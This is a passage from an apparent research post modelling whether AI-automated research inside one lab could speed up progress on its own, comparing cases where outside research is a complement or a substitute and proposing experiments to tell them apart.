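| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1.9 | 1.5 |

In the harmonic case, even an infinite number of automated researchers would not raise the input above 2 or the speed above 1.52. A software-only takeoff in one lab would therefore be impossible unless ideas got easier to find, as in Whitfill and Wu's model when labour can hardly replace compute. With an outside share of 0.2, the lab would reach a speed of 2.4 in the harmonic case, compared with 7.0 if the inputs were interchangeable.

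This lab still reads all outside research. It is slow because outsiders are slow, so it would gain from helping them. If outsiders' research quadrupled, the lab's speed would rise from 1.5 to 3.2. Labs are now doing the opposite. METR quotes Anthropic's statement that it limits how well Claude Fable 5 can help with building frontier language models.

Secrecy adds a separate loss. The formula gives a research input of zero if nothing comes from outside, which is unrealistic because the lab keeps its old papers and can reinvent some of what it misses. If those sources replaced half of the lost inflow, the lab would run at about today's speed despite doing 32 times as much research. If they replaced only a quarter, it would run at 66% of today's speed. Compared with keeping access to outside research, the lab would be a third slower in the first case and more than half slower in the second.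 The loss in the interchangeable case is 1.8%.

### Telling the two cases apart

The harmonic case is probably too pessimistic for a leading lab. Leading labs' research has grown much faster than universities', and if the two were strong complements, the labs' growth should have been slowing towards the universities' pace. Nobody has reported such a slowdown. But this is a weak test, because labs borrow mostly from other companies, whose research has grown about as fast as the labs' own.

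Everyday data can't settle the question either, because the two cases look alike until a lab's research has far outgrown everyone else's. With an outside share of half and outsiders' research unchanged, the speeds are:

| Growth in the lab's own research | Speed if interchangeable | Speed if complements ($\sigma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 times | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 32 times | 5.4 | 1.5 |

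Google's report of no significant acceleration is what we would expect in the complement case, but also if AI had not yet added much to Google's research input or if a shortage of compute was holding the research back. A lab whose own research had grown eightfold could tell these explanations apart if it had measured that growth and knew that compute was not the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu's method of estimating $\sigma$ relies on price changes, so it won't work for outside papers, which are free. Economists could use publication delays instead. For example, when Google DeepMind holds back a strategic paper for six months, they could later compare how fast rivals progressed on that topic and on similar topics where no papers were delayed.

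A lab could get a quicker answer by giving two teams of agents the same compute and the same literature up to some date, then passing new papers to only one team and comparing their progress after several months. The Anthropic experiments include a very small version of this. On sycophancy, agents without the literature survey closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for agents that had it. Taking away internet access made no detectable difference. This suggests old papers matter more than continued access, but each figure comes from a single run, and few useful papers would have appeared in two days anyway.

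Another test is to have agents try to rediscover a known idea. If a model trained only on text from before late 2024, with a modest budget for experiments, came up with an optimiser as good as Muon, that would be strong evidence that agents can reinvent outside ideas. Repeated failure would be weaker evidence that they can't, because a model that old would be much less capable than the ones a lab would use in a takeoff.
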